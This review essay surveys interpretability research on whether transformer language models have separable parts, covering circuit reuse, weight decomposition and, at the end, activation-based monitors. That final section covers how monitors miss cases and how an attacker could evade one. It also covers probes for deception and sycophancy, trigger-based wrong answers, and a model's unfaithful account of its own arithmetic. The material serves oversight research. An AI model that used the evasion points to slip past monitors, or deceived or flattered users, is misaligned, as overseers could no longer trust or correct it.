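Earlier studies had treated overlap between circuits as a sign that two tasks share a procedure. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. In the second task, the model is given a list of three objects with their colours and has to name the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

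In both tasks, some heads first detect that a word has appeared twice, and at the end "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Between these steps, the name task uses "inhibition" heads, which steer the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name and leave the other one to be copied. The colour task instead uses a different set of heads, which pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked those heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

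The model was not very good at the colour task, and the researchers traced part of the problem to the inhibition heads, which suppressed all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Adjusting four heads to work as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They then identified a circuit for each operation by learning a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues did, but over activations instead of weights. Several circuits could also do tasks they were not selected for. For example, the circuits for swapping and for repeating a string were good at copying. The researchers also combined circuits, for instance by taking every unit that belonged to either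 of two, and got subnetworks that could perform operations beyond those of the original circuits.

Li and Subramani object that a shared component may be one that every task needs, so it isn't evidence of a shared procedure. In their experiments, even the component circuits for addition and science questions overlapped. This objection weakens the evidence from string editing most, because the ten operations are all related and any two circuits might overlap simply because both have to read and write strings. Mondorf and colleagues also evaluated the circuits by running them on their own, which tests whether they are sufficient for the task but not what the model would lose without them.

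The objection is weaker against the study of names and colours. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks cannot have inflated the 78% overlap. They also note that a published circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in a smaller version of the model, though this is only one informal comparison. The repair is better evidence than any overlap, because the researchers used what they knew about one task to predict how to fix another. The change also affected the later heads as expected from the name circuit.

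### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap can also mislead. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave models a simple copying task. After seeing A B C D, some other tokens, and A B C again, the model has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits, this time defined as sets of connections between components, from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

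Circuits for rare and common tokens differed in a statistically reliable way, but tests found almost no difference in what they did. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They took the connections that all the circuits shared, added those that had appeared for only one frequency band, and measured how much accuracy improved. The additions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

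In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%, barely more than the 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The likely cause is redundancy. If either of two connections is enough for the task, the search has to drop one, and tiny differences in the data can determine which. An overlap of 37% between circuits for two tasks would therefore mean little without knowing how much two circuits extracted for the same task overlap.

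The researchers also checked that their tests could detect real specialization. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for copying and recall, and the tests found differences in both structure and function in those six. The negative result covers only connections between whole components, so the networks might still use different features within those components to handle rare tokens.

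### Four cognitive domains in larger models

The most extensive evidence for separation comes from much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues tested six of them on 46 tasks in four domains: language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats or breaks) and social reasoning (such as inferring what somebody feels). They chose these domains because different networks in the human brain support them, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested in brain scanners.

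Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching on the last token before the answer and kept the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain, compared with 3.0% between tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

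Then they ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on other tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. Performance on each domain's tasks also fell more when that domain's own neurons were removed than when another domain's were, so this is a double dissociation between domains. It separates broad domains rather than individual tasks. Arithmetic and computer code share many neurons, so the result gives little reason to expect that one could remove a single kind of reasoning without impairing related kinds.

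The size of the drops also depends on how the neurons are ablated. In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with those from the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with these values, but by only 8.0 with average values and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. The damage remained selective, so the neurons carry information that matters for their domain. But deleting one task's neurons left most of the domain's other abilities intact, so removing a whole domain would mean deleting many more.

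Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain the result. To test this, the researchers ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which did well on the language tasks but much worse than chance on all three kinds of reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. In addition, grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts recovered the domains much less well than grouping them by neurons. These controls make it unlikely that the wording of the prompts explains the whole result. They do less to rule out the effect of the answers, which are often similar within a domain, such as numbers for most of the arithmetic tasks.

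### How the partitions form

*Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026), a study of the first steps of training, gives some reason to take the last concern seriously. Li and Li trained a 410-million-parameter language model from scratch twice and applied attribution patching at every step. For each of 14 tasks of the same kinds, they selected the top 1% of neurons (983).

The main comparison was between two nearly identical grammar tasks. In one, the model chooses between "boy" and "boys" after "that" or "those", and in the other it makes the same choice for irregular nouns, such as "axis" and "axes". Before training, when the weights were still random, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their selected neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance. A third task required the same agreement but put an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish", and it shared less than 3% of its neurons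 with either of the others.

A network with random weights has learned no grammar, so this overlap must come from the inputs, the answers and the network's architecture. The effect of the adjective suggests that surface form matters a lot. In tests with artificial sentences, changing only the answer word replaced about 85% of the selected neurons. Overlap measured this way therefore does not prove shared processing, and the ablations by Han and colleagues are better evidence of it than their overlaps.

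The overlap between the two main tasks grew unevenly during training. In one run it jumped at step 19 and again at step 80, when it passed 50%. The other run had two similar jumps at slightly different times. Neurons kept entering and leaving the shared group throughout. In the first of these runs, 165 neurons belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered or left at least three times. A partition can apparently stay stable while most of its neurons change groups.

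The physical-reasoning tasks showed no lasting separation. The model was barely learning them, which fits the GPT-2 result and suggests that separation develops only once a model starts to master the tasks.

Han and colleagues propose that models develop separate parts to prevent interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of people's motives at the same time. Mixing these could corrupt all of them, or cause learning in one domain to overwrite another. Li and Li reply that interference can't be the origin of the partitions, because the pattern exists before learning. Their evidence rules out interference as the cause of the initial overlap. But that overlap doesn't yet affect the model's behaviour, and interference could still explain why the partitions later grow and begin to affect it.

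Both runs covered only the very beginning of training, and Li and Li did no ablations. They also can't explain why the two runs differed in several details, partly because the runs used different numerical precision. For now, their results are a warning about how to measure separation and a suggestive account of how one pair of grammar tasks came to share neurons.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

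Li and Subramani found that components are barely specialized, while Han and colleagues found that neurons are highly specialized. These results are compatible because a whole MLP block can serve every domain even if different neurons inside it serve each one. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains in the same middle and late layers. Both studies found that unrelated tasks share few neurons and closely related tasks share more.

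The two studies disagree more about how much damage spreads to other tasks. In Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy on most tasks by about a quarter or more of its original value. In Han and colleagues' larger models, removing one domain's neurons reduced accuracy in other domains by only 2.5 points on average. The difference is probably partly because Li and Subramani removed a larger share of the neurons, nearly 1% in this case against 0.1%. When Han and colleagues raised the share from 0.1% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop in accuracy grew from 18.3 to 43 points on tasks in the same domain and from about 2 to 16.6 points on others. The specificity gap in Li and Subramani's neuron circuits shrank as the circuits grew, from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG.

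The few neurons that matter most to a skill are also the most specific to it, so deleting more of the skill does more damage to everything else. Removing a skill completely, rather than just weakening it, is therefore likely to do more damage to other skills than in the most favourable results. Editing methods that change whole weight matrices can also affect other tasks, since many tasks depend on the same matrices.

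Li and Subramani tested nothing larger than 4 billion parameters, and they note that a bigger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. Han and colleagues tested larger models, but their results do not settle this because they added up the scores across all of a task's examples and did not report whether each example used the same neurons. Heads and neurons may also both be the wrong units, and directions in activation space or pieces of the weights might work better.

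### Shared machinery and generalisation

Overlap between circuits, treated so far as a problem, would be an advantage if general-purpose operations are what let models handle new contexts, as Li and Subramani suggest. They give learning from examples in a prompt as a likely case. The repair of the colour task fits this view, since mechanisms known from sentences about names also worked for colours. The view also fits the finding that circuits for string editing can be combined to do new operations.

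But a network can succeed without sharing circuits between tasks, as Csordás and colleagues' LSTM did when it learned addition twice. Such duplication may be practical for two sums but much less so for a model that has to handle millions of situations.

None of these studies directly tested whether models that share more components across tasks also generalise better. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sun, which found that a model generalises better if its circuits are stable across inputs. That finding is about consistency within a task, though, and a model could have a stable circuit for every task even if no two of those circuits overlapped.

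If the favourable view is right, shared components would make some kinds of oversight easier and others harder. Researchers who worked out what a mover head does would understand part of how the model performs many tasks, as Merullo and colleagues hope. But deleting that head to remove one dangerous skill would also impair the harmless tasks that depend on it.

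## Can decomposing the weights reveal parts that heads and neurons hide?

Attention heads and neurons are features of a network's design, and nothing in training forces skills to line up with them. If a skill is spread over several heads that are each also used for other skills, no choice of heads will isolate it. That could explain why Li and Subramani found circuits that were either consistent across examples or specific to one task, but never both.

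A single head can also contain several parts. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weights of each head and MLP block into perpendicular directions, then trained a mask to find the directions that a task needs. A small share of these directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour. The "name mover" heads, which copy a name into the answer, combined several overlapping functions.

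### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

A weight matrix W turns one vector into another. It is always possible to write it as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the input points along its "read" direction v, then adds that amount of its "write" direction u to the output. Researchers hope that each piece does one recognisable job and that the network needs only a few pieces for each input.

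Decomposing weights is difficult because the same matrix can be written as a sum of pieces in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could consist of one piece for each number, or of one piece that copies their average to both places and another that adds half their difference to the first place and subtracts it from the second. The weights alone don't determine which description is better, but the inputs may. If only one of the two numbers is ever nonzero at a time, each input needs just one piece under the first description but both pieces under the second.

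Singular value decomposition, which Ahmad and colleagues used, is computed from the weights alone. It also can't produce more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can't give every feature its own piece when features are in superposition. Parameter decomposition avoids both limits by learning the pieces from the network's behaviour on data. An early version used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered, and researchers had to choose in advance how many to keep. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced this with a trained estimate of each piece's importance, tested by removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces. The method was demonstrated only on toy models.

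### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, extends the method to a small language model. The new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the pieces to meet four requirements.

The pieces must be faithful to the parameters, meaning they add up to the original weights, with an extra term for whatever they fail to capture. Training keeps this term small and treats it as something the model doesn't need.

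The description must also be minimal. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. A piece has to stay if its importance is 1, and should be removable without changing the model's output if its importance is 0. Training penalises high values of g, so a piece should get a high value only if the model's output depends on it.

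Mechanistic faithfulness, the strictest requirement, says that the output must stay about the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces one removes, and whether one removes them wholly or partly. In practice, training multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the piece is untouched. If g is 0, the piece may be fully present, absent or anything in between.

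Finally, each piece should be simple. The form uvᵀ already limits what one piece can do, but two unrelated jobs can sometimes fit into it. A further penalty discourages this by growing slightly faster than the number of times a piece is needed. For a piece needed n times, the penalty is n log₂(1 + n), up to a constant. One piece needed 8 times has a penalty of 25.4, while two pieces needed 4 times each have a total penalty of 18.6, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

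### Why the worst combination matters

Without the third requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table. Each training text could have its own invented piece, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more piece could make them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition would look faithful and extremely minimal, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works. The lookup table fails when pieces invented for other texts stay partly switched on, because they spoil the output.

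Random removal catches many such false decompositions but not all of them. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces shift the score of the right answer by +5 and −5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing random amounts of each typically shifts the score by about 2, which is easy to notice. Now suppose there are 100 pieces, half shifting the score by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Random removal typically shifts the score by only 0.3, because the changes mostly cancel, but removing just the negative pieces shifts it by 5. Random tests would almost never find that combination, so VPD also runs an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without this search, they found removals that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

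The same example shows how the test can be too strict. In a network that packs many circuits into shared neurons, idle circuits leak small amounts of positive and negative noise. An unrestricted search could keep all the positive noise and delete the rest, which would break the output even though none of those circuits was in use. In their evaluations, the researchers therefore make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it can exploit systematic flaws but not noise that happens to line up on one text.

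### What the pieces of a small model do

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed 205 of them for an average token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when some of the pieces are missing. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows when the model reached the same loss in its original training run.

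| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The percentages look worse than the losses because most of a training run goes into small late improvements. Still, the 205 pieces leave out much of what the model learned.

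The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, wide networks trained to imitate an MLP block using only a few units at a time. With each method's usual training, VPD predicted text better than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output, but these transcoders were fragile. Some had learned to work with clean inputs from the original model. With those inputs, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18, but when they had to work with each other's errors, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, whereas VPD can only use weights the model already has.

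Transcoders also tend to split one general feature into many narrow ones when they have more units. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether the number available was half or four times that in the main experiment.

Attention pieces have weight in several heads, which is only weak evidence that the heads work together. Attention to the previous token provides better evidence. In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, so a researcher would normally call it the "previous token head". VPD instead found a pair of pieces, one for each side of the attention calculation, that produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing one of the pair from the original model sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had no visible effect. Another pair, which links words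 such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", was concentrated in one head, with a weaker presence in a second. So heads are sometimes reasonable units, but researchers can't assume this in advance.

### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main routes to this prediction. The first starts with pieces in the first MLP block that respond to "princess" and produce a signal for something like femaleness, which attention in the last layer carries over to "lost". The second uses MLP pieces that respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely. Deleting the final attention piece of the femaleness route from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

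A circuit of only six pieces reproduces the prediction, giving "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer but don't fully explain it, because they leave out the pieces that favour other words and the pieces that hold them back. A circuit chosen to survive the search contained 150 pieces, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443.

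The circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the princess circuit. The six-piece version of the prince circuit predicted "his" even when the researchers ran it on the sentence about the princess. This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default unless evidence that the subject is female overrides it.

Ablating everything outside a small circuit can therefore make a computation look far simpler than it is. The mask that Ahmad and colleagues trained on directions within heads carries the same risk.

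### Rewriting emoticons by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":(". Several pieces in the third MLP block respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere, such as an ordinary colon. The researchers replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with the one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

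To measure side effects, they compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon, and on ordinary text throughout the dataset. They also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples had a better balance of effect and side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but a worse one across the dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples had a better balance than the hand edit both near emoticons and across the dataset.

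The hand edit works, but ordinary training works better when there are enough examples. Editing by hand is useful mainly because it needs no labelled examples and one can see what has changed. The researchers call the task "cherry picked" because they chose it after noticing that the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. A hackathon project on the same decomposition, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, offers some further support, since fine-tuning worked better through a single piece specific to German than through a broader selection.

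Neither experiment removed a capability. Bushnaq and colleagues mention erasing a model's knowledge of biology as a possible use, but that would require deleting many pieces together, which is a harder test than redirecting one.

### Splitting the activations instead

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for separation in how a model stores information rather than in how it processes it. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the model's activations and divides the new coordinates into subspaces, without anyone specifying in advance what the subspaces should contain.

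The method trains a rotation of the activations to reduce the distance between nearest neighbours within each subspace, because the correct division makes this distance small. Suppose that activations store two unrelated quantities along perpendicular directions, and that each quantity has ten possible values at irregular intervals. In a sample of 50 activations, nearly every one will share its position along either of these directions with at least one other. Along a diagonal, the two quantities mix and there can be 100 different positions, so most activations will have no exact match.

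There is also an argument from information theory. The amount of information that the subspaces share is

total correlation = H(h₁) + H(h₂) + … + H(h_S) − H(h)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, h is the whole activation and h₁ to h_S are its parts. Rotation doesn't change H(h). Shorter distances between neighbours roughly mean lower entropy in the parts, so reducing them also reduces the shared information. The method starts with many small subspaces and merges any two that still share too much.

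Huang and Hahn's method for finding subspaces recovered the groups almost perfectly in toy models with known groups of features. In GPT-2 Small, they tested it on five pieces of information whose role in the model was known from earlier circuit studies, such as the identity of the previous token. They swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between two inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean almost entirely in one subspace, the method averaged 0.71. The best alternative, which grouped features from a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.56, and a random rotation scored 0.21. The lead is less secure than these averages suggest, because Huang and Hahn chose their settings using the same tests, and the alternative did better on two of the five before adjusting for the size of the subspaces.

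Their most interesting result comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model read a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later had to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It could copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics", and it copied about 60% of the time. The researchers then replaced the contents of a subspace with 256 of the model's 1,536 dimensions, using the contents from a version about an invented person the model knew nothing about. This made the model copy every time. Changing the same subspace in a way that should disrupt only copying had no effect. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered for copying but not for recall. They found similar subspaces in Gemma-2-2B.

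This double dissociation, found without labels, shows that the model carries information from the two sources separately and uses both, although the same heads might still process them. The researchers warn that nobody knows the full circuits involved. The method allows only rotations, so it would probably miss parts like those in Saha and colleagues' motion-and-colour networks, which only a general linear map could separate.

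A method can produce separate modules even if the network has none. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group the neurons of models with up to 7 billion parameters by the kinds of text they are active on. The method assigns each neuron to exactly one group, so the groups cannot overlap.

### The network's own parts, or a convenient description?

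If a network had one true set of parts, a good method should find the same set every time. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times from different random starting points and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score about 0.13. Transcoders that imitate one layer at a time were more consistent across runs, scoring 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output scored only 0.35 to 0.44, so the training objective may cause much of the disagreement.

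The researchers doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers can be correctly described as copying each number separately or as copying their average and difference. If both numbers are usually nonzero, either description takes two pieces for most inputs.

An overseer may not need a unique description, as long as changing the pieces has the predicted effects. The removals that reduced attention to recent tokens and turned "her" into "his" changed the original model, as did the emoticon edit. These results are better evidence than a piece responding to a recognisable kind of text.

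VPD is weakest on the requirement it was designed to meet, that the model's predictions should survive the removal of supposedly unimportant pieces. The divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals, and 25 after 160 steps. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 11, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. The researchers argue that a decomposition only has to survive removals someone might realistically make. That is reasonable for small edits, but deleting everything related to a dangerous skill would be a large, systematic removal, and it is not known whether the decomposition would survive that.

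A reader of the researchers' summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a different worry, which is that VPD favours pieces that matter on few tokens, while the circuits behind something like strategic deception might be active most of the time. VPD can find pieces that are often active, since the pair responsible for attention to recent tokens was important on more than 96% of tokens. But it penalises them, so it might break up a general mechanism or describe it poorly.

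### Cost and scale

Decomposing even this small language model took a lot of computation. Going by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, some 19 times as many as the part of the model it helps to decompose. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. By the usual rule of thumb, training this network took about twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the repeated runs needed to test removals. Decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts might take less computation. Another option is to train a model with sparse weights from the start.

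The summary describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to single matrices from larger models and asked a language model to pick out which of five texts did not belong with a given piece. For Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing. VPD needs careful tuning, so a run by its developers might do better, but the result suggests that the method does not scale easily.

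Cao and colleagues think that a large model's final output is too distant from a matrix deep inside it to be a good training signal. They instead train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, and tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations. The judge's accuracy on Gemma-2-2B rose to 62%, and the method also worked on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. But they left out the training terms that make pieces hold up under arbitrary removal, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. The pieces from the 8-billion-parameter model were therefore tested less strictly than those from the 67-million-parameter model. The largest model in Han and colleagues' study of cognitive domains is about 1,800 times the size of that smaller model.

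## Does separation make a model easier to monitor?

Monitoring a large model might not require decomposing it completely, which may not be possible for a long time. If a dangerous capability, such as designing viruses, had its own part of the network, an overseer could watch just that part and raise an alarm whenever it became active.

### Coverage and specificity

A monitor that watches one part of a model needs coverage, meaning that every use of the capability passes through that part, and specificity, meaning that little else does. This specificity differs from the specificity gap, which measures how much performance on a task drops when a part is removed. A part could have a large gap and still be active in a lot of harmless text.

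Harmful requests are rare, so a monitor that flags even a small share of harmless ones can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever a particular part of the model is active. If that part is active for 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, 100,000 requests will produce 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.5% of alarms will be correct. If the part were active for every harmful request, this would rise only to 4.8%, whereas cutting its activity on harmless requests from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

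A monitor whose flags are usually false alarms can still be useful if it takes little compute, since it narrows 100,000 cases down to about 2,000 for a slower check. The five harmful cases it misses may be a bigger problem. If they share a feature, such as an unusual phrasing, an attacker who discovers that feature can use it to get past the monitor every time.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Looking inside a model can reveal things that its own account of its reasoning does not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They used a transcoder in place of the model's MLP neurons and drew an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others as the model reached its answer.

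The graph contained two parallel paths that together gave 95. One estimated the size of the sum, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this version of the question showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic in a different way. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so this example alone doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.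 However, Lindsey and colleagues also report cases where such reasoning did not match the model's internal process.

A monitor that watched only the last-digit feature would miss some things, but it would detect sums that most readers would not recognise as arithmetic. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 was due to end at minute 45, and in academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which the model can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

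But the feature covers only one pair of digits, so a monitor for addition would have to watch many others. The feature also doesn't show what the sum is for. It could help work out a restaurant bill or a dose of poison, so a monitor that treated it as a sign of harm would flag many harmless sums.

Tracing is also unreliable as a routine check. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their graphs describe an imperfect replacement for the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses each graph's overall structure to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones, so a person doesn't have to interpret each graph. This kind of monitor uses the computation itself but doesn't require each skill to have its own part.

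### Three kinds of sycophancy

A behaviour can be easy to read from a model's activations even if no particular part of the model produces it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong, in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They gave the model 948 situations that put it under social pressure to agree. In each one, it played four roles: a person motivated by warmth, one seeking approval, one avoiding conflict, and a neutral one.

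The sycophantic replies were hard to tell apart. A language model correctly identified which of five personas (one deliberately blunt) had produced a reply 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But from layer 14 onwards, a linear probe on the activations separated the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly.

The researchers then looked for the directions and attention heads behind each kind. They added eight directions to a neutral run to see how much of the change in behaviour they reproduced. They also removed directions and heads from sycophantic runs and compared the damage with the damage from deleting a whole layer's output.

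| | Warmth | Approval-seeking | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change reproduced by adding 8 directions | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Heads that matter mainly for this kind, out of 96 tested | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative damage from removing 32 directions | 6.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Relative damage from removing the top 10 heads | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Approval-seeking is the most compact in the activations, but it has no attention heads of its own. Warmth has 26 of its own, though removing the most important ones does little damage. The first-row figures for warmth and conflict avoidance varied enormously between situations, so only the approval-seeking figure is reliable. According to the paper's abstract, the three kinds rely on "distinct attention circuitry", but in its results they mostly share the same heads.

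Shared heads can produce a compact signal, as they did in the small transformers that tracked several hidden processes. Suppose eight heads each add 1 unit along the direction for approval-seeking, while also doing other jobs. A probe that reads the total gets a clear signal of 8, but no single head would make a good monitor, and removing one still leaves 7. Removing the directions probably had a small effect partly because the researchers removed them only at the last token and in one layer at a time, so later layers could still read the persona's description from earlier in the prompt.

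That description also means the probe might have detected only the instructions. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote scenarios without personas, and a new probe separated the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy. However, each kind had its own type of scenario, such as an angry opponent for conflict avoidance, so this probe may have detected the situation instead of the model's response to it. The researchers acknowledge that patterns in the text could explain the separation.

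The original probe transferred poorly to the new scenarios, with 45% accuracy in the best layer compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.7% after the researchers adjusted for differences in the average and spread of the activations between the two sets. A monitor trained in one setting may therefore need recalibrating before it works in another, even if the behaviour can still be read from the activations.

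### Does monitoring need separate processing?

A probe needs only a readable representation, so monitoring doesn't strictly require factored computation. Some probes that read only activations do well. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses one direction per layer to detect harmful prompts. On one 7-billion-parameter model, its monitor averaged an F1 score of 89.3 out of 100 across eight benchmarks. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

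Monitoring can also work when the signal is spread across many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive answers to factual questions, repeatedly removing the directions they found and looking for more. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. The probes' accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but 70% to 80% in those with more than 7 billion and above 90% in versions trained to reason.

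It is harder to know whether such a probe covers the cases that matter most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be reacting to a trigger. Internally, this might have little in common with deliberately misleading someone, so a probe that catches every one of these wrong answers could still miss every case of deliberate deception.

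Even a clearly separate representation may not make a good monitor. Earlier research had reported that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. If so, a monitor could catch harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this idea on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Using prompts that one model refused and another answered, they measured how closely each model's harm score followed its own decision. A value of 0 means the two are unrelated, and a direct reading of the decision gets about 0.45. At the end of the user's request, the value for the harm score was 0.04, so the two representations were largely separate at that point. Just before the reply, it was 0.23.

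In one test, harmful prompts were reworded to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful. The models themselves refused 32% of the harmful prompts and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a published monitor called Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful prompts when it read the activations at the end of the request, and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 24%. Reading the activations just before the reply raised Latent Guard's figure to 44%, but there it was largely detecting the model's tendency to refuse. A monitor that relies on this tendency is least useful for harmful requests that the model would readily answer, and those are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

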